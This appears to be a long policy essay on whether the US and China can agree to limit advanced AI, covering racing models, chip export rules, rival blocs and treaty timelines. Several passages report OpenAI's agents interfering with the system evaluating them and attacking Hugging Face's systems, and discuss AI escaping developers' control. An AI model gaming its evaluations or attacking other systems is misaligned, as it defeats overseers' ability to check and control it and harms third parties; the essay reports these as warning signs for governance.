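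If two states each value racing alone at 5, mutual restraint at 4, a mutual race at 1 and holding back alone at 0, each does better by racing. When the other state holds back with probability p, racing is worth 1 + 4p on average and holding back is worth 4p. Both states therefore race, and each ends up with 1 when it could have had 4. Alex Capri of the National University of Singapore describes the American and Chinese position as a prisoner's dilemma of this kind in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*.

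A penalty for cheating can change the second case. Suppose a state that breaks an agreement loses 3 if the other side detects it, and the chance of detection is d. Against a partner who restrains, cheating yields an expected 5 − 3d, which is less than the 4 from restraint if the chance of detection is above one in three. If inspectors had only a 30 per cent chance of finding undeclared chips, a penalty of 3 would be slightly too small to deter cheating, but a penalty of 4 would be enough.

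Each state still needs some confidence that the other will comply, because a partner who is also cheating cannot punish cheating. On this assumption, restraint is the better choice when p × d is more than one third, where p is the probability that the other state complies and d is the probability that cheating is detected. With a 50 per cent chance of detection, each state must think the other at least 67 per cent likely to comply. With certain detection, 33 per cent is enough. Better inspection therefore reduces the trust that an agreement needs.

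The model has only one round, but real governments would face the same choice every year. Each could threaten to go back to racing for good if the other cheated. With a payoff of 5 for cheating, that threat is enough to keep both restrained, even without a penalty, if each round has at least a one-in-four chance of being followed by another. The threat fails if the first government to cheat wins so completely that there is no next round, which is what people who expect superintelligence soon fear.

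The model also treats each government as a single player that knows both sides' payoffs and never punishes a partner by mistake. It leaves out any third country or company that could race while the other two hold back. It also assumes mutual restraint is the best outcome, which some experts dispute. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects five papers commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. In hers, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the period before AGI, when states are unsure what their rivals can do, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage in effect replies that speed is the danger, because it leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument depends on the race being open, but governments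 that think they are in a race have strong reasons to hide what they are doing.

### Washington wants to win

In September 2026 Trump put the American position in four words: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" When Democrats asked Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, to delay a recess so that Congress could pass AI safeguards, he said that rushing regulation would mean losing the race to China. Senator Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese. And Representative Kat Cammack wrote that Beijing would be "perfectly happy to watch Washington scare America into slowing itself down", as quoted in The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?*

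All of these remarks compare winning with losing and leave out the possibility that both sides hold back. David Sacks, Trump's adviser, considered it but told Fox News that China had "already rejected" slowing down, according to the Associated Press. If he is right, p is close to zero and racing is the better choice in either version of the model.

Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News that the US government sees risks in AI, but that its main concern when it deals with China is technological competition. This priority helps explain why Trump opposes global regulation, since any rule that binds the leading country may hold it back more than it holds back the others.

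Winning the race to AGI may bring a smaller advantage than the slogan suggests. In another of the RAND and Perry World House papers, James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let a state destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, or build a perfect defence against them. Nobody can rehearse such an attack in realistic conditions, and the rival can respond with decoys, isolated networks and other ways of delivering its weapons. If that is right, winning the race would not let the United States dictate terms to China. It could still bring a large economic or conventional military advantage, so racing alone might still be tempting.

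Karl Mueller writes in the same volume that leaders act on what they believe a technology can do. He advises a country that is ahead not to oversell the military power of AGI to a nervous rival, because a rival that expects a decisive defeat may attack first. Trump's slogan does roughly the opposite. Mueller also notes that a government has limited influence over these beliefs, because companies raising money have good reason to exaggerate.

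### Beijing suspects a trap

China's government has also rejected calls for a slowdown. According to Wang, it sees them as an American effort to assert technological dominance. It has accused the United States of suppressing Chinese companies in order to build a "monopoly of the AI industry", and it responded to Amodei's proposal in much the same way.

A government could hold this view and still take the dangers seriously. China has about a fifth of America's computing capacity, so it would lock in its disadvantage if both countries stopped adding chips. It has for years made a similar argument about nuclear weapons, resisting formal talks because its arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). On 19 November 2026, Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin reaffirmed in Shenzhen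 that nobody can win a nuclear war. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no date and made no commitment to reduce their arsenals. China would probably find a common limit on training runs easier to accept than a freeze on chips, because the limit would constrain the leading country more.

Some American analysts share China's doubts about the companies calling for caution. Analysts at PitchBook, a financial data company, described the safety appeals of OpenAI, Anthropic and others as "tactical market strategies", according to Mint's *America versus China*. They also argued that audits and slower development could keep out smaller competitors that release open models, as many Chinese developers do.

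The two countries may not fear the same thing. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, says that Chinese leaders do not see AI as an existential threat. Because companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have limited computing power, the leaders think AI is a long way from improving itself beyond human control. According to Chan, they worry more that people could use AI to start a mass movement against the Communist Party. His account may be too simple, since Xi warned of a "loss of control" in June 2026, and Yi Zeng, who heads a safety institute in Beijing, has written that the danger of human extinction is growing by the day. But Chan's account would explain why these warnings have not led to any limits.

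### When both sides fear losing control

Rivals are more likely to cooperate if each thinks its own AI might escape its control. Suppose racing alone is worth 5 to a state that keeps control of its system and −5 to a state that loses it. If the chance of losing control is q, the expected value of racing alone is 5 − 10q. When q is 10 per cent, this value is 4, the same as for mutual restraint. When q is 20 per cent, it is 3, as in the first version of the model, where two states will both restrain themselves if they trust each other enough.

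Both governments have to share the fear, however. If only the American government thinks it might lose control, China still gains from racing alone, and the Americans know it. Scientific exchanges are therefore more useful than they may look, because evidence that changes minds in both governments also changes their incentives. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press that the two presidents only needed to acknowledge the risks to both countries to create political space.

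Governments can also reduce some dangers without agreeing to anything. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment uses the term "AI safety in parallel" for an approach in which each country continues to develop AI but makes it safer for the sake of its own national security, whatever other countries do. A nuclear precedent dates from 1962, when an American defence official publicly described the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar, which would not have harmed the United States.

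Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, doubts that a coordinated slowdown is the right way to approach Chinese firms and officials. She suggests sharing good practice in cybersecurity, working together against terrorist misuse, and opening low-level government talks on technical details. These steps are realistic because they do not require either side to slow down, but for the same reason they would not help much if fast development is the main danger.

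### Wagman's pact without trust

Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks an agreement could go further even though the United States and China will not trust each other. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) starts from the same problem as the model, that it is rational for a state to hold back only if it is confident enough that the other will too. She would limit the agreement to which catastrophes to avoid and when to slow down. She would leave out privacy, censorship, military use and the values AI should serve, because the two governments won't agree on them soon.

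The agreement would list early warning signs, which could include a rapid increase in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, sudden progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities, and an unusual jump in computing power use. If the signs showed that a dangerous ability was developing faster than the safeguards against it, both countries would slow or pause specified kinds of development. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. She wants cheating to be detectable and to have consequences serious enough to make compliance strategically sensible, as the penalty does in the model.

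The list improves on a ban on "superintelligence" because inspectors can observe at least some of the signs. But the governments would have to set a threshold for each one. One sign had arguably appeared before Wagman published her proposal, when OpenAI's agents tried to interfere with the system evaluating them during the Hugging Face incident. The United States and China would still have had to agree on whether it was serious enough to act on.

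Her own field shows what this kind of cooperation can achieve. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), where she chaired a group on risk, sets standards against money laundering without a treaty. Its members, including the United States and China, review one another's laws and publish a list of countries with serious weaknesses. Banks elsewhere then treat business with those countries as riskier. The United Arab Emirates joined the list in 2022 and left it in 2024 after tightening its controls. This pressure works less well on the strongest members. In 2016 the FATF gave the United States its lowest mark for transparency about who owns companies, but did not put it on the list. A pact on AI would have to influence the United States and China, the two countries that are hardest to shame or exclude.

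### The chip rule of November 2026

The rivalry damages the talks most through export controls. Since October 2023, American rules have stopped exporters from sending advanced AI chips to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. But the rules did not expressly forbid a data centre in another country from renting computing time to a Chinese company. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

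On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department released a rule to close this route. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026), or about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips (VOA, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*).

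At the speed assumed earlier, 750 H100s would take just over a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough computing power for ordinary work, but not enough at one site to train a frontier model. Sites that share the work count as one. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence, and the rule also covers using remote access to train models for restricted companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Exporters need separate licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on.

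This could hurt China badly. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had estimated that nearly a third of China's advanced computing would come from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027, and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council said that export controls upset China more than almost anything except Taiwan, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026).

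China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over a new US rule on AI chips and said it went against understandings between the two leaders, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. The Business Times describes one such tacit understanding, in which the United States held back new technology restrictions while China kept critical minerals flowing. American officials were already complaining that shipments of rare earth magnets were too small and too slow. Each government therefore thought the other was failing to keep a bargain that was never fully written down. This dispute is a discouraging precedent for the oral understanding on military AI that the presidents reportedly reached the same week.

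The rule also took effect at an awkward time, on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The Commerce Department said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed its work on the rule, and Bessent, who runs the Treasury and leads the AI talks with China, pushed it through, according to a Politico report cited in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. Chinese officials could reasonably see this as bad faith, but Bessent's role also means they are talking to someone who may be able to offer them relief on chips.

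John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, defended the rule, saying it closed loopholes China had exploited for years. The rule also serves Amodei's plan, which depends on a larger American lead. But controls encourage China to make its own chips. When the rule came out, shares in the Chinese chipmaker SMIC rose as much as 9 per cent, while those of two AI developers fell more than 6 per cent. If Chinese factories eventually supply most of China's chips, foreign inspectors will find it harder to keep a complete register of them.

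### Pax Silica and its rival

On 15 November, the day before the chip rule, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration. The partners were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. All belong to Pax Silica, the American-led group on technology supply chains. The signatories promised to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, and to work together against theft and smuggling that could threaten national security. They also proposed five working groups, including ones on supply chains and security, according to Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026).

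The State Department said in 2025 that Pax Silica was meant to reduce "coercive dependencies", not to isolate any country. But Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings and divisions along ideological lines, VOA reported.

China launched its own grouping, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in Shanghai in July 2026. It has grown to 37 members, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam. The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* (2026) compares the two groups to NATO and the Warsaw Pact but also gives reasons the comparison is too strong. Pax Silica is a non-binding declaration with 26 signatories, and Kazakhstan belongs to both groups. Days after signing the declaration in San Francisco, Australia agreed to a dialogue with China on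 AI safety, and Singapore's prime minister discussed cooperation on AI in health care and manufacturing.

The American side is not a closed bloc either. Singapore signed the Pax Silica declaration on 15 November, and a day later the United States listed it among the countries that need special licences for advanced chips. The group also depends on China, which is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals. Pax Silica could help with a future agreement on chips, since Japan and South Korea already belong to it, but at present it organises them to compete with China.

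### Why inspectors would see too much

Some obstacles would remain even if both governments wanted a deal. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the last of the RAND and Perry World House papers, argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. A technology falls into this zone when its military and civilian uses look alike and it is used across much of the economy and the armed forces. The similarity makes cheating easy to hide, and the widespread use means that an inspection thorough enough to find cheating would also expose secrets unrelated to the agreement.

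Nuclear inspections avoid the second problem, because an inspector in a nuclear power plant learns little about a country's tanks or submarines. Inspecting a large AI model, however, might reveal its algorithms, its training data and how the armed forces or a company planned to use it. Vaynman and Volpe therefore consider proposals for an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed. They expect the problem to spread to other weapons as AI makes it quicker to adapt civilian technology for war. For example, a cargo ship with an AI navigator could carry missiles without a crew and look like any other cargo ship.

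The barriers to inspection are not insurmountable, since counting chips exposes no code and sealed computers could eventually protect much of the other sensitive information. But the major powers are unlikely to let inspectors use such computers in their military laboratories.

Vaynman and Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies, rather than a treaty on AI itself, to keep military AI visibly different from civilian AI. Members could require hidden digital marks, special chips or separate networks for military systems, and refuse to share military AI with countries that didn't follow the rules. Policy has created this kind of distinction before. American and Soviet long-range missiles and space rockets once had similar launch sites, but by the 1970s both countries kept missiles in hardened underground silos and launched space rockets from above ground.

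The proposal gives more weight to commercial stakes than most do. Companies join restrictive schemes when buyers pay more for certified products, when governments help with the cost, or when staying out would be worse. American chemical firms risked losing $600 million a year if they were excluded from markets regulated under the Chemical Weapons Convention. AI companies that want to sell to armed forces would have a similar reason to join.

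However, Vaynman and Volpe's cartel depends on assumptions that many advocates of a halt would reject. It assumes that members can't keep an advantage secret for long and that reaching AGI first wouldn't let any of them eliminate its rivals. In the model, these conditions make an agreement fairly easy to sustain because cheating is less valuable and another round is more likely. Without them, the cartel fails when states need an agreement most. It would also do little about a civilian system that escaped its developer's control.

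### Treating AI risk like a pathogen

The two governments have an incident channel but have not agreed on how to define an incident or superintelligence. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, argues that the usual comparison with a Cold War hotline is part of the problem. Nuclear weapons belong to a few states, which keep them in known places under clear chains of command, whereas most AI risks come from systems that spread like a disease.

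Openly released models show how fast this can happen. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models, Chinese models' share of the traffic grew from a small minority in February 2026 to a majority in September. They handled about two-thirds of the traffic from poorer countries. According to a Mozilla report cited by Mint, the best open models, many of them Chinese, were only 4.4 months behind the best closed American ones. A hotline to Beijing is of limited use if the model that causes an incident is running on a server in Lagos and no one in the Chinese government knows who downloaded it.

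Competition gives both China and the United States reasons to release more models openly. China wants the world to adopt its cheap models, and Bessent has said that the United States needs more open models of its own to counter them. A government that restricted releases would lose customers and influence if the other did not, so the same dilemma applies here.

Public health already has the kind of reporting rule that an AI early-warning system would need. Under the International Health Regulations, a government must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours if an outbreak meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it could spread to other countries, or it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. Negotiators could write a similar test for AI without first agreeing on what superintelligence is. The Hugging Face attack would probably have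 required a report under such a test, since it was serious and unusual and involved another company's systems.

The comparison also shows what can go wrong. Chinese officials were slow to share information about the new coronavirus in early 2020. When South Africa promptly reported the omicron variant in 2021, many countries banned flights from southern Africa. A government that reports an AI incident would need some assurance that other countries will not respond by banning its companies' products. Trump ordered the United States to leave the World Health Organization in January 2025, so he may not welcome a system for reporting AI incidents that is based on its rules.

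### A promise that may not last

The American president can make and cancel policy quickly, which makes his promises less reliable. A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, but a successor can abandon an agreement that was never submitted to it, as Trump did in 2018 with the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. According to The Tribune, he has promised to appoint an "AI czar" while calling the wider alarm about AI a "hoax".

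Chip policy has been just as unstable. The Commerce Department once advised that export rules did not cover renting out computing power, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out. The department now says its 2023 rule already banned renting to Chinese companies. The November rule also formally rescinded the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which had set up worldwide licensing in January 2025 and was never enforced.

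Domestic politics may explain the timing of the November rule better than strategy does. Jensen Huang, the industry's best-known opponent of chip controls on China, had just resigned as head of Nvidia amid a controversy. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, said the controversy had driven the rule. Chen Hong of East China Normal University also blamed domestic pressure, along with rivalry between departments. If they are right, Beijing may conclude that even an American government that wants a deal could drop it after another controversy.

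China's leaders don't face competitive elections, but they aren't fully predictable either, and they have suspended military talks in anger over unrelated issues. Mueller advises that promises of rewards work best when the benefits continue over time and stop if the other side misbehaves. The United States could, for example, license a limited number of chips each year for as long as China admitted inspectors. Neither government would then have to rely on the other's good faith for more than a year. American critics of China would still call this a concession, and the chips could end up helping China's armed forces.

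### The countries without a seat

Middle powers worry instead that the United States and China might agree and then expect everyone else to follow. The Tribune's columnist wants India to help define "incident" and "capability threshold" before the two powers present their own definitions as settled.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which Vaynman and Volpe treat as a model for their cartel, kept India from buying sensitive nuclear technology until it won a disputed exemption in 2008. People who find a small club efficient may therefore underestimate how much outsiders will resent it. For now, India has stayed out of WAICO but has signed the San Francisco Declaration, as The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* reports. India has some influence because the two powers are competing for its market, but it could lose that influence if they started to work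 together.

Smaller countries have fewer options. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia have joined China's organisation and now need American licences for advanced chips. An agreement between the two powers might give them more stable access to chips, or it might make their low priority permanent. They cannot tell which, because nobody has invited them to the negotiations.

The European Union is in a different position because its AI Act already sets binding rules, including for foreign models sold in Europe. An American-Chinese standard weaker than the Act would put pressure on European regulators to relax it, and the Trump administration already criticises European technology regulation. The EU could also ask for a say in the international rules in return for restricting sales of ASML's chip-printing machines.

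Russia has less to offer and may be harder to include. It belongs to WAICO, and the November chip rule applies to it as well as to China. Its companies do not lead in frontier AI, so the United States and China could limit most of today's largest training runs without it. But Russia can use open models in its armed forces, and its nuclear weapons make threats of force against it very dangerous. If training later became cheap enough for Russia to build frontier systems, the United States and China would have to persuade it to accept limits it had not helped write.

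## Can a framework be built in five years?

Governments have sometimes brought a major agreement into force within five years of opening talks, but in the eight cases below they never did so within five years of recognising the danger. Anyone who uses past treaties as a guide to AI therefore has to say whether the five years are counted from the opening of talks or from recognition of the danger.

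### How long past agreements took

The table measures time from two starting points. The first is when governments, scientists or campaigners publicly treated the danger as a matter for international action. The second is the first formal proposal, draft or negotiating session that led to the agreement.

| Agreement | Danger recognised | Talks began | Signed or adopted | In force | Years from recognition | Years from start of talks |
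|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency | November 1945 | December 1953 | October 1956 | July 1957 | 11.7 | 3.6 |
| Partial nuclear test ban | March 1954 | May 1955 | August 1963 | October 1963 | 9.6 | 8.4 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | November 1945 | August 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 24.3 | 4.5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | June 1925 | July 1969 | April 1972 | March 1975 | 49.8 | 5.7 |
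| Chemical Weapons Convention | June 1925 | March 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | 71.9 | 17.1 |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer | June 1974 | January 1982 | March 1985 | September 1988 | 14.2 | 6.7 |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone | June 1974 | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 14.5 | 2.1 |
| Ban on anti-personnel landmines | October 1992 | October 1996 | December 1997 | March 1999 | 6.4 | 2.4 |

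The starting dates involve some judgement. The table counts the Non-Proliferation Treaty from the first American draft, but the U.S. Department of State's history, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, goes back to a Western proposal of August 1957, which makes the total more than twelve years. For chemical weapons, the UN disarmament office's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* counts 12 years of negotiations. The British Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office (2022) counts about twenty because it starts in 1972, when states signed the biological weapons convention and promised to keep working on a chemical one.

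In the table, the median agreement came into force about five years after talks began and about 14 years after people recognised the danger. If governments recognised the danger of advanced AI at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the end of 2031 would be eight years later. Only the landmine ban took less time to go from recognition of the danger to coming into force.

The table contains only agreements that succeeded, so these figures make diplomacy look better than it is. The best-known failure is the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the UN on 14 June 1946. It would have given an international authority a near-monopoly over the dangerous parts of nuclear energy and punished violators without a veto in the Security Council. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the weapons first and discussing checks afterwards. Neither side changed its position,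 and the plan had failed by early 1947, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

American officials prepared the plan in about five months. It failed because the Soviet Union wanted its own bomb and the United States would not give up its bombs until controls were in place, not because drafting was slow. A similar dispute about which step comes first could easily arise with AI, for example if China wanted access to chips before it admitted inspectors and the United States wanted the inspectors first.

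### What made the fast ones fast

The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol needed only nine months to agree on a text. It covered eight chemicals, and the largest producer, DuPont, earned around 2 per cent of its revenue from the main group, CFCs. DuPont could also expect to sell the substitutes. British scientists had already reported the Antarctic ozone hole in May 1985. Governments could report their own production figures, so nobody had to design an inspection system. The negotiators also built on earlier work, including three years of talks on the Vienna Convention and an American ban on most CFC aerosols in 1978.

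The biological convention was fairly quick to negotiate for a worse reason, because it had no verification measures, as the OPCW (2020), which carries out the chemical weapons ban, points out. The United States had already renounced germ weapons in 1969, so it gave up little by signing. The Soviet Union signed too, then secretly built the largest germ weapons programme in history. Governments later spent more than six years negotiating a protocol with inspections, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. If negotiators leave out checks to save time, they may not be able to add them later.

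Disagreements over verification also explain much of the delay in banning nuclear tests. The National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)* attributes the eight years of talks to verification problems, different approaches to security and shifts in Cold War tensions. In July 1963 the three governments left out underground tests, which they could not agree how to verify, and finished the text within ten days, according to *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. The Cuban Missile Crisis, in which the two powers had stepped back from nuclear war only months earlier (Kimball and Boese 2003, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*), had also helped. But however frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev were, they would not have had a nearly finished treaty to sign without the earlier years of talks, which had settled many of the disagreements.

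Supporters of the landmine ban saved time by leaving out the governments that would have slowed them down. In October 1996 Canada invited states to return in just over a year to sign a ban. The supporters negotiated outside the established disarmament forums, where a single country could block a decision. The treaty was ready on time, but the United States, Russia and China did not join. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave, because they feared a Russian attack and Russia had never given up its mines.

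The rule for entry into force can also add or save years. The test ban needed ratification only by its three original parties and took effect two months after they signed. The biological convention needed ratification by 22 governments, including the three that held the official copies, as Tuzmukhamedov records, and took almost three years. The later Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires ratification by 44 named states. The UN adopted it in 1996, but by August 2026 nine of those states, including the United States and China, had not deposited ratifications, according to the reference publisher EBSCO.

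### Which of these conditions hold for advanced AI?

Few companies produce advanced AI. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, counts around five in the race, or a dozen at most, and two governments have power over nearly all of them. This is the most encouraging similarity to the ozone case, although it applies only to frontier AI.

Negotiators can choose a narrow subject. A rule on incident reporting or on training runs above a compute threshold is no broader than a list of eight chemicals. But unlike the chemicals, which stay the same, a fixed compute threshold soon goes out of date.

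Good substitutes are much harder to find for advanced AI. A refrigerator with a different coolant still keeps food cold, but a company that agrees not to train a better model has nothing equivalent to sell. Companies also have more reason to oppose a limit with each data centre they build. Ferguson cites estimates that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle will invest between $4 trillion and $9 trillion over the next five years, the same years in which governments would be negotiating.

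AI has already caused a fairly small shock. The United States and China announced their incident channel about ten weeks after OpenAI realised that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. The attack may have helped, although the two governments were already planning to talk, and it did not frighten them into discussing limits. A worse accident might, but waiting for one is dangerous. People survived the Cuban crisis and the ozone layer can recover, but if the first unmistakable warning about AI is a system that nobody can stop, there may be no chance to negotiate afterwards.

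Governments could agree more quickly on a statement of principles or a promise to report accidents if they left out verification. A cap on training would not work well without it, because the gains from cheating could be large and the evidence is easy to hide. The Soviet germ programme is a better guide to such a cap than the ozone agreements, in which few governments had a military reason to cheat.

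### Ferguson's case for détente

Niall Ferguson, a historian at the Hoover Institution, wants the United States and China to reach an arms control agreement on AI before they face a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis. His June 2026 working paper argues that such a crisis is closer than most experts assume and would probably be over Taiwan and its chip factories.

He compares the American position in 2026 to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. His main evidence is Mythos, an Anthropic model that found serious flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. By his account, China had nothing equivalent and would not for at least six months. Xi might therefore fear a crippling American cyberattack and decide to act first. China could do so without invading Taiwan, by asserting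 a right to collect customs duties on the island's imports and leaving the United States to decide whether to resist by force.

Ferguson thinks the United States and China would both gain from détente, a deliberate easing of tension between rivals. He argues that the Soviet Union delayed serious arms limits until it had caught up, but that China should want to talk now because it is behind and vulnerable. He also thinks the United States has less power than it believes. In 2026 its forces struck thousands of targets in Iran but could not reopen the Strait of Hormuz at an acceptable cost. Since 2024 its government has spent more on interest than on defence, so it cannot easily afford an open-ended arms race.

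He proposes that the two powers use their joint dominance of advanced AI to stop models as capable as Mythos from spreading, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty tried to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. AI companies would separately make a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public when criminals or hostile states are certain to use them.

The warning about Taiwan is plausible, and the test ban gives some support to Ferguson's view that a weaker power may sign early, since the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than the United States in 1963. But the Baruch Plan is evidence against it. In 1946 the Soviet Union was more vulnerable than it would ever be again, and it still preferred to build its own bomb. Ferguson answers that Truman showed more restraint than American leaders do today. Less restraint would make China more afraid, but also less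 willing to trust an American promise.

Ferguson's non-proliferation proposal has a timing problem. He cites Anthropic's estimate that open models, foreign programmes and others would match Mythos within six to 18 months, which means in 2027 at the latest. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took almost three years from first draft to signature, and it covered bombs that needed scarce materials. By the time governments had agreed to keep Mythos-level models out of other hands, anyone might be able to download one. An agreement would therefore have to cover models that do not yet exist, and he does not explain how negotiators would define them or how anyone would check compliance.

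The Cuban comparison also weakens Ferguson's hope of avoiding a crisis. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline and signed the test ban within ten months of the confrontation, after years of managing neither. Fear made those agreements possible. Ferguson wants an agreement without a similar scare, which would be better, but his own example gives little reason to expect it.

### AI is not a warhead

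Unlike nuclear weapons, AI is a commercial product with thousands of ordinary uses, so critics doubt that negotiators can learn much from nuclear diplomacy. Nabil adds that governments dominate nuclear technology and keep much of the expertise secret, while companies, start-ups and universities all develop AI and share a good deal of what they learn. He thinks an agency designed to monitor governments and nuclear plants would be poorly suited to such a varied field.

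The objection is a good one against any plan to treat all AI as a weapon, but weaker against rules for the few frontier developers. Nuclear technology also has commercial uses. Ferguson notes that the world has 436 working power reactors, alongside about 12,300 warheads, and much of the Non-Proliferation Treaty concerns the reactors. The Montreal Protocol covered CFCs, which had no significant military use and were found in ordinary products such as refrigerators, foam and spray cans.

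Commerce did make the nuclear talks harder. States without nuclear weapons feared that inspections would put their industries at a disadvantage, because the nuclear powers would not have to accept any. To reassure them, the United States offered in December 1967 to let international inspectors into all its nuclear facilities except those with direct national security significance. According to the U.S. Department of State's history, the agreement was not signed until November 1977 and came into force in December 1980, 13 years after the offer. China reached a similar arrangement for some civilian sites only in 1988.

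This history is more discouraging for an AI agreement than the differences between warheads and chatbots. The leading power took 13 years to establish a legal basis for inspections even at civilian sites it had volunteered. An AI agreement would need inspectors in the most valuable laboratories of the two leading powers within five years.

### Ways to shorten the work

**Interim agreements.** Governments can sign a temporary deal and set a date for replacing it. The United States and its allies did this in 1964 with Intelsat, an organisation that built and ran a global system of communications satellites. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) contains the text. The agreement needed only two governments to come into force, and did so on 20 August 1964, the day it opened for signature. Other governments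 could apply it provisionally while they waited for approval at home. A committee had to recommend permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, and the United States had to call a conference within three months of the committee's report. The members were to aim for a new agreement in force by 1 January 1970.

Governments met the first two dates and missed the third. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the committee reported in December 1968 and the conference opened in February 1969, but governments agreed on a text only in May 1971. The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) gives 12 February 1973 as the date it came into force, three years late. The interim agreement stayed in force until its replacement was ready, so nothing collapsed in the meantime.

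The interim deal was quick because it favoured the United States, which started with about 60 per cent of the votes. Its partners accepted this in return for a promise to renegotiate, and the permanent agreement capped the American share at 40 per cent. China might accept an unequal temporary deal on AI if it trusted a similar promise. But Intelsat gave its members a service they all wanted, and the Soviet Union stayed outside and launched a small rival. Forethought offers Intelsat as a model for building AGI jointly with allies, but it is a much less useful model for how rivals could agree to hold back.

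A closer precedent for rivals is the Interim Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972, two and a half years after their talks on strategic arms began. It froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years, and each side checked the other mainly by satellite. It did not limit warheads, so both sides put more of them on each missile. They too missed their deadline, as the agreement expired in October 1977 without a replacement. The next one, signed in 1979, never came into force, though both countries said they would keep respecting the limits.

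In an AI agreement, better training methods would have the same effect as the extra warheads. If compute needs keep falling threefold a year, the same cap would allow a member to do 243 times as much after five years, but only nine times as much after two. An interim cap on training should therefore last a much shorter time than the missile agreement, or be lowered automatically.

Negotiators also have to choose what happens if they miss the deadline. If the interim deal continues, as Intelsat's did, the country it favours has little reason to hurry. If it lapses, a country that wants to race only has to stall until then. A short automatic extension with steadily stricter limits might put some pressure on both countries, but neither would find it easy to accept.

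Governments do not have to finish one step of a treaty process before starting the next. They signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone a year before its parent treaty, the Vienna Convention, came into force. A framework convention on AI, like the one Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose, would save time only if specialists worked on the first limits while governments were still ratifying it.

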